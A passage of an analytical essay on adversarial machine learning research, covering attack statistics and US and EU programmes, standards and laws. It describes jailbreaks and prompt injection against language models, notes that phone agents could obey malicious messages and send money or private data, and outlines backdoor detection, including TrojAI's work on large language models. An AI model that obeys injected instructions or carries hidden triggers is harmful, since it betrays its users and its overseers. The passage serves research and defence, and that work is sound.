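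Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures make this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network in *VanillaBench* misclassifies 0.56% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker would need about 179 attempts on average. Against a robust network with 93.27% accuracy on these pictures, the attacker would need about 15.

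To show how narrow the protection could be, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the leading defence for handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within the usual limit, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer's team left the digit alone but changed the background without limit, and the network got every altered picture wrong. They also drew a single line across each picture at a random position and angle, which required no knowledge of the network. The median number of attempts before a mistake was six.

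People could still read these digits easily, so the network's errors were real. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can resist small changes without resisting large ones. It is much weaker evidence about cameras and cars, because the pictures were simple digits.

### Why researchers still study small changes

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it, and the paper includes his view. His colleagues argued that a network that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that security depends more on whether an attacker can find the mistakes easily, repeat them, and use them against several networks. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered picture for each original. These pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, yet most undefended networks get them wrong.

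Goodfellow therefore wanted developers to estimate how often an attacker would be present, rather than assume never, which would be too optimistic, or always, which would be too pessimistic. The paper reproduces an example from his work with two colleagues, in which one robust network was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. The more recent CIFAR-10 figures give a similar threshold, roughly 8%, if all errors are equally serious. Goodfellow and the critics agree on the need to know the real conditions of use, which most papers did not estimate.

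Small changes also make testing easier. If a person has labelled a picture "cat", researchers can assume that every nearly identical picture also shows a cat. A computer can then generate any number of test pictures and mark the answers automatically. With large changes, a person might have to check each picture. Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the small-change problem in 2014 as a simple exercise, hoping that a solution would also work on harder problems.

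This is a good reason to study small changes as a test of reliability, even without an attacker. But Gilmer and colleagues found that the best solutions did not carry over to other kinds of change. Even the simple exercise was hard to score, as the many broken defences showed. Goodfellow still thought the work could teach researchers something basic about neural networks that might eventually help security. The criticism mostly does not apply to a paper that makes this more modest claim.

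Others argue that research should come before criminals develop the attacks. Zhang considers a version of this view, that attack research deserves more attention than defence until researchers understand the main threats. The history of adversarial training supports starting early. More than a decade of work has only partly removed the weakness, so a carmaker that waited for the first deliberate crash would have no complete fix to install.

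But this argument applies to every imaginable attack, so it gives no reason to study one before another. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should prepare for future threats, but want them to favour threats with a plausible attacker. By that standard, substituting a picture for a phone's camera feed deserves more attention than making an invisible change to a stop sign, because criminals have already made money from the camera attack.

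### Whether deployment caused the growth

Research on machine learning security began before the products that papers now cite to justify it. Tekeste and colleagues, whose survey goes back to 2002, point to a workshop on machine learning and adversaries at the NIPS conference in 2007 and a seminar on machine learning and security at Dagstuhl, a German research centre, in 2013. Deployment was one reason for this early work too, but the deployed systems were mainly spam filters.

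The later growth matches the arrival of neural networks in products more closely. Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and sorted them into attacks and defences. Both types were rare until about 2015. From around 2016, attack papers outnumbered defence papers, and the gap widened from 2017 to 2022, after large technology companies had released software for running networks on phones. The apparent fall after 2022 is probably misleading, because overviews take time to write and cite few recent papers.

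But deployment and security research could both have grown because deep learning had started to work well. That success led companies to put networks in phones and brought thousands of new researchers into the field, some of whom would have studied attacks even if no product had existed.

There is little evidence that research is concentrated on widely used products, as it should be if danger to products were the main cause. Phones are among the most common devices that contain neural networks, yet Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review of on-device models covered only 71 peer-reviewed works from seven years. Waseda's program selects about three times as many papers on adversarial examples in an average month. The comparison is rough because the review had a narrower subject and stricter entry rules, but the difference is very large.

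The national figures fit no better. Between 2019 and 2024, American companies put driverless taxis on public roads, but the number of American articles on adversarial machine learning fell by 9%. Among companies, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and IBM published the most, with 120 to 140 articles each. No carmaker is on the observatory's list of the ten leading companies, although Baidu, which runs driverless taxis, is there with 52 articles. Carmakers may do such work without publishing it. Zhang points out that companies often keep their defences secret, while academics have strong reasons to publish attacks.

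Free benchmarks are a more convincing explanation for much of the growth. A student can download CIFAR-10, attack a public network within an agreed limit on changes to the images, and compare the result with other researchers' results. Testing a car takes a car, a safe place to drive it and hours of repeated drives. Zhang suggests that benchmark datasets, standard threat models, dedicated workshops and greater visibility at major conferences accompanied the expansion after 2017. Government funding also supported some of the work.

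Publishing an attack is often easier than publishing a defence. An attack paper may need to show only one new failure, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the network slow or inaccurate. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and journals, but 1.12 to 1 at AI ones. At CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, it was 4.64 to 1. Deep learning has spread into the same phones and cars for all these researchers, so differences in what each community rewards explain the pattern better than deployment does.

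The exact ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends on which surveys Zhang included. A survey of black-box attacks cited 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers, while surveys of particular defences cited more defence papers. Zhang reports an average ratio of 2.15 for another set of surveys, but this average gives great weight to surveys that cite few defences. Adding up all the papers cited in that set gives a ratio of about 1.6.

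Striking demonstrations probably attracted researchers as well. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a blog post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, says that one attack "seems to have captured the imagination of many researchers". Its writer had found the original picture cute but not useful, because the attack needed exact control of the pixels and access to the network. This is only one reader's impression, but a picture that a person reads correctly and a computer gets absurdly wrong needs little explanation, so it suits newspapers as well as conference talks.

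Deployment can also encourage research by giving researchers systems to attack, whether or not those systems put anyone in danger. This is clearest with language models. Zhang quotes an overview that found a surge of papers on one privacy attack after OpenAI released its GPT models. Anyone with an account can test a popular chatbot, and each new version is a new target. A car's neural network may affect many people's safety, but academics find it much harder to study because the manufacturer keeps it closed.

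### Towards language models and robots

Tekeste and colleagues describe a recent move from small changes in the input to attacks on what language models are told to do. These include prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The titles on Waseda's list for August 2026 show how far this has gone:

| Subject named or clearly implied in the title | Papers | Share of 226 |
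|---|---|---|
| Language models and systems built on them, apart from robots and vehicles | 85 | 38% |
| Robots | 9 | 4% |
| Face recognition and the detection of people | 6 | 3% |
| Cars and driving | 5 | 2% |
| Drones | 1 | Under 1% |
| Everything else | 120 | 53% |

The language model row includes papers on vision-language models, detectors of machine-written text, and agents (language models that use software to carry out tasks). About a dozen papers under "everything else" probably belong in the language model row too, but their subject is unclear from their titles. The rest of the "everything else" row includes papers on ordinary image classifiers, malware detectors, image generators and mathematical theory.

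One month is too short to show a trend, but the program's scores hint at one. The program learned from the papers on Carlini's list, so a high score means that a new paper resembles the older work. Only 5 of the 40 papers that scored at least 90% have titles about language models, compared with 27 of the 55 that scored below 50%. Much of the new research therefore differs from the older papers on the list. The program probably misses some of this research, so the true share is probably higher than 38%.

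Waseda University also keeps a list of papers on attacks and defences involving driving systems, drones, robots and other machines controlled by AI. It goes back to 2013 and sorts papers by type of machine. It is a better source for these subjects than the August titles, because a paper on traffic signs may not mention cars in its title, and some attacks on vehicles do not use adversarial examples.

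All nine August titles about robots concern machines that use some form of language model. Six are about vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and written instructions into movements. The other three are about robots or similar agents that take instructions from a language or vision-language model, including one that researchers tried to hijack with a piece of paper. The growing interest in robots is therefore largely part of the move towards language models.

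Research on phones has changed in a similar way. The four August titles on Android phones all concern agents that operate the phone for its owner, not networks stored inside apps. An agent that reads a malicious message could obey it and send money or private data, whereas a photo editor that misreads a picture only spoils the photo. These papers have a stronger case for urgency than many older ones, but they address a different weakness. Although the two lists together contain about 16,500 papers, that total is poor evidence of concern about cars and cameras in particular.

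## Government programmes, standards and laws

A government that funds research into neural network security shows more clearly that it considers the problem a priority than one that only calls it urgent. Imposing a legal duty on manufacturers is a stronger sign still. But officials mostly rely on the same experiments as academics, so even a law is weak evidence that attacks are happening unless lawmakers were responding to real incidents.

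### Research on deception and backdoors

In February 2019 DARPA, which funds early-stage research for the US military, announced a programme called GARD to develop defences against adversarial examples and poisoning. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave as its main example an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software had supposedly read as a 45 mph speed limit. In the experiment, by Eykholt's group, the car only carried the camera, and the network did not control it. DARPA did not base its case for the programme on a real incident. Hava Siegelmann, who ran GARD, described attack methods as still in their infancy and wanted defences ready before they matured.

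DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out 48 months of work in three phases. DARPA complained that most defences worked only against particular attacks and that much of the research used data too simple for a useful test. Teams had to defend networks that process large photographs, and also sound or video. Each phase included at least one physical test. DARPA excluded attacks on military systems because it considered the programme basic research.

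DARPA measured defences with four accuracy figures. N is the accuracy of an undefended system without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new one. The two main scores were

(M − P) / (N − P) and (M − P) / (B − P).

The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The second compares the accuracy it restores with what the existing defence restores. For images, the first score had to exceed 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The second score had to exceed 1.3, then 2, then 3.

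GARD's targets were ambitious, judging by results on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network's accuracy on that dataset falls from 94.78% to zero under attack, while the best robust network gets 74% of attacked pictures right. Its first score is therefore about 0.78, which would pass the second phase but fail the third, where a network would need to get about 90% of attacked pictures right. Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to level off at roughly 90%, however large the network. GARD's photographs were also much larger than CIFAR-10's, which probably made the task harder.

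For sound and video, the new defence had to restore more than 100 times as much accuracy as the existing one by the third phase. If an undefended system gets every attacked input wrong, a new defence can meet that target only if the existing one gets fewer than 1% right. DARPA must therefore have thought that existing defences for sound and video barely worked.

Most of the results listed on DARPA's *GARD* page are tools for other researchers. They include the Armory platform for testing defences, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the APRICOT set of photographs of printed patches, and practice defences from Google for researchers to analyse. When DARPA (2021) publicised these resources, it again gave the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure as the reason for concern.

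Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in March 2024 that GARD had also built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. The 2024 request shows a real but modest commitment. Results on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition benchmark, suggest that neural networks remained vulnerable to attack after the programme ended.

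IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors in finished networks. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) gives the growing use of AI in intelligence work as the reason. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a hypothetical network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

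TrojAI's teams built detectors and tested them in rounds on specially prepared networks, and IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The programme began with simpler networks and later included large language models, according to *The IC Is Reining In Trojan AI Intruders*, a page by Peraton, one of the contractors.

One approach is to look for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in a network's weights. Another, called trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label t, a typical detector looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which marks where the pattern goes, that solve

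min over m and p of the average of L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t) + λ × (size of m),

where x is an ordinary picture, f is the network, L measures how far its answer is from t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. If a few pixels are enough to turn almost any sign into "speed limit", while every other label needs a pattern covering half the picture, the network probably has a backdoor.

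TrojAI's researchers found "natural" Trojans, patterns that act as triggers although nobody planted them. These make sabotage harder to prove. TrojAI's tests measured how well detectors worked on networks prepared for the purpose, so they do not show how many networks in use have backdoors.

### Testing military systems

By 2025 DARPA was more cautious about what the published attacks had shown. Its page on SABER, a programme for testing military systems, states that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks on a battlefield were largely unknown. The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that researchers had usually given the attacker the model's weights and precise control of the input, and that an enemy on a battlefield could not count on either.

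SABER plans two exercises of nine months each. In one, a team of testers tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle travelling to a destination. In the other, the team tries to make drones fail their missions. The team receives no passwords or model weights in advance, and can combine printed patterns, hacking and interference with sensors. The exercises measure whether attacks succeed against the whole system, which most physical experiments did not.

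But the rules limit what the exercises can show about step 3. Testers may hack into a vehicle to change the weights of its neural network, but they may not directly take over the steering. An enemy who had broken into the vehicle could do either, and might find taking over the steering easier. The exercises could therefore show that attacking the network works and how much money and time it takes, but not whether other attacks would take less.

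In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems a contract for the SABER programme, worth $3.9 million according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA had expected to make several awards, so SABER's total budget may be larger.

### Research plans

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, drew more attention to the subject between the GARD and SABER programmes. *Defending America in the AI Era*, part of the commission's final report of March 2021, lists attacks on AI systems among the emerging threats to the country. The commission wrote that engineers had, with rare exceptions, treated protecting AI as an afterthought, and that only a very small percentage of AI research went towards defence against adversaries.

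Security's small share of AI research does not prove neglect, because most AI research is about getting systems to work at all. Researchers around the world still published about 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning between 2019 and 2024. The commission also stated that attacks were already affecting commercial systems, but this is weak evidence about cameras or cars because the claim is broad enough to cover spam and malware filters.

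Some officials wanted better AI security partly so that AI would be used more widely. The NSCAI warned in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that leaders would not adopt systems that routinely failed to work as designed. DARPA worried in its call for SABER that known vulnerabilities might make the military less willing to use AI.

Current US policy dates from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a programme on adversarial robustness, among other subjects. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan also recommended a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI. Such a centre could help fill gaps in the public record of attacks. In September 2025 the White House named adversarial robustness as a research priority, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

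DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out five research problems: poisoned training data, attackers that adapt over many attempts, groups of AI agents in which one works against the others, systems that keep learning after deployment, and credible measurement. DARPA calls the threat to national security systems direct and growing, but does not name an attack on a system in use when discussing these problems. It argues that public money is necessary because the work offers companies no immediate profit. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) gives the expected funding as $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year, shared between robustness and two other subjects.

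Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, is the main source of public research money in Europe. One of its 2023 cybersecurity calls offered about €15 million for research on the security of robust AI systems. It also funds ELSA, a network of universities and companies that works on secure and safe AI. These commitments are small compared with the billions that companies now spend on building AI systems.

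### What the standards ask for

The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* gives researchers and regulators common definitions. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system useless to everyone, cause particular errors, extract private information or put a generative system to a forbidden use. NIST intends the definitions to inform later standards and practical guides, and the document does not require anyone to test a product.

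NIST considers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, the most resilient defences against evasion. It acknowledges that all three reduce accuracy or require more computation, and that no known method protects against every attack. This assessment agrees with the laboratory evidence for step 4 and is largely based on it.

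NIST also cites real attacks that ID.me detected in the second half of 2020, when there were more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for American unemployment offices. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. This count is unusually useful, but calculating p, the share of predictions under attack, also requires the total number of checks. The count leaves out attempts that ID.me failed to detect, and the methods listed do not include computed patterns.

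The European standards body ETSI goes further than NIST by setting requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that ETSI's earlier specification had 13 principles and 72 provisions covering a system's life from design to disposal. National standards bodies then approved a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which explicitly covers deep neural networks.

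ETSI's standard requires developers to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, analyse threats such as data poisoning, test a model's security before releasing it, and protect the data and software they get from suppliers. It does not set a minimum accuracy under attack, so two firms could both follow it and sell networks that differ greatly in how well they resist the same adversarial patch. The standard is voluntary, though a customer can make it binding by putting it in a contract.

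The International Organization for Standardization published a separate document for carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. To follow it, carmakers must derive safety requirements for each AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, control the quality of training data, test the component, and document an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also watch for new problems once the car is on the road.

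ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification, covers safety rather than security. A carmaker that follows it has to consider what happens if the neural network misses a stop sign, and the resulting safeguards may also protect passengers when a vandal's sticker causes the mistake.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming these attacks in a legal requirement. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

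Article 15 does not specify an attack that every system must withstand, or a pass mark. Another article requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures they have defined in advance, which could include robust accuracy. Because of the words "where appropriate", a developer whose system faces no plausible attacker could reasonably argue for a less demanding measure, much as Raff and colleagues recommend. European standards bodies are supposed to turn Article 15 into more precise technical requirements.

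The article's scope depends on which systems the law classes as high-risk. The biometric systems it lists are those that identify people at a distance without their active involvement, sort people by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. A station camera that compares passengers' faces with a watch list is therefore covered, if the law allows its use. Ordinary security cameras that detect people without identifying them are generally not covered, nor are cameras that only read number plates.

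The list also leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. That exempts face unlock and most of the selfie checks banks use to open accounts, even though criminals have more reason to attack liveness detection than most other networks on phones. The list was designed around threats to people's safety and rights, not the likelihood of an attack.

Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not directly apply to motor vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components under existing vehicle law. The altered stop sign, often cited in arguments for urgency, is therefore mostly a matter for vehicle regulation.

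The Article 15 duties were not yet enforceable in October 2026. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards were late, so the postponement does not necessarily mean officials had become less worried about attacks.

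### Rules for cars and connected devices

UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, predates the AI Act. The European Union has required it for new types of vehicle since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test its protective measures before approval. It must also monitor attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The United States does not apply the regulation.

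An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider. Most are conventional, such as false messages, malicious updates and stolen keys. One entry covers manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Tape over a camera would fit this entry fairly well, but a sticker on a road sign fits less easily because the camera is working properly and nobody has touched the car.

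Regulation 155 does not mention adversarial examples or require tests against them. Manufacturers must consider relevant risks beyond those it lists, so an approval authority could ask for such a test. But it could also accept a manufacturer's view that altered signs are a matter for safety engineering, and two authorities might well disagree.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers phone apps and connected devices such as smart speakers, doorbells and home cameras, but exempts cars that follow EU vehicle safety rules. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess the risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test its security regularly and provide updates, usually for at least five years. These requirements would directly address flaws like the Wi-Fi setup bug in Wyze's cameras, and the problem of home devices that remain in use after their updates end.

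The binding requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act do not mention adversarial examples. Under its preamble, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks when they assess risks. If a doorbell camera is not high-risk, its manufacturer has to decide whether a printed pattern that hides a burglar from its detection software reveals an exploitable vulnerability. If so, the manufacturer may be unable to remove that vulnerability completely.

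| Document or programme | Stated concern | Public money | Enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Deception of AI in critical infrastructure | $10 million requested for 2024 | None |
| TrojAI | Backdoors in intelligence systems | Research contracts from 2019 | None |
| SABER | Unknown risks to battlefield systems | $3.9 million to BAE Systems | None |
| AI Forge | Attacks on national security systems | Up to $3 million per project | None |
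| NIST's catalogue | Attacks as AI spreads | No research grants | None |
| ETSI's standard | Security of AI in general | No research grants | Only through a contract or a law that adopts it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unsafe behaviour of AI in vehicles | No research grants | Only through a contract or a law that adopts it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoning and adversarial examples | No research grants | From December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
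| UN Regulation 155 | Cyberattacks on vehicles | No research grants | In force: a vehicle type that fails cannot be approved |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Insecure connected products | No research grants | Mostly from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

The strongest legal duties are the least specific about neural networks. Regulators wrote them mainly to address ordinary hacking, which had a long record of incidents. The AI Act's preamble describes attacks on training data and trained models but cites no case of either.

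Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. If regulators decide that using an adversarial patch counts as exploiting a vulnerability, a camera maker would have to report any such attack it noticed.
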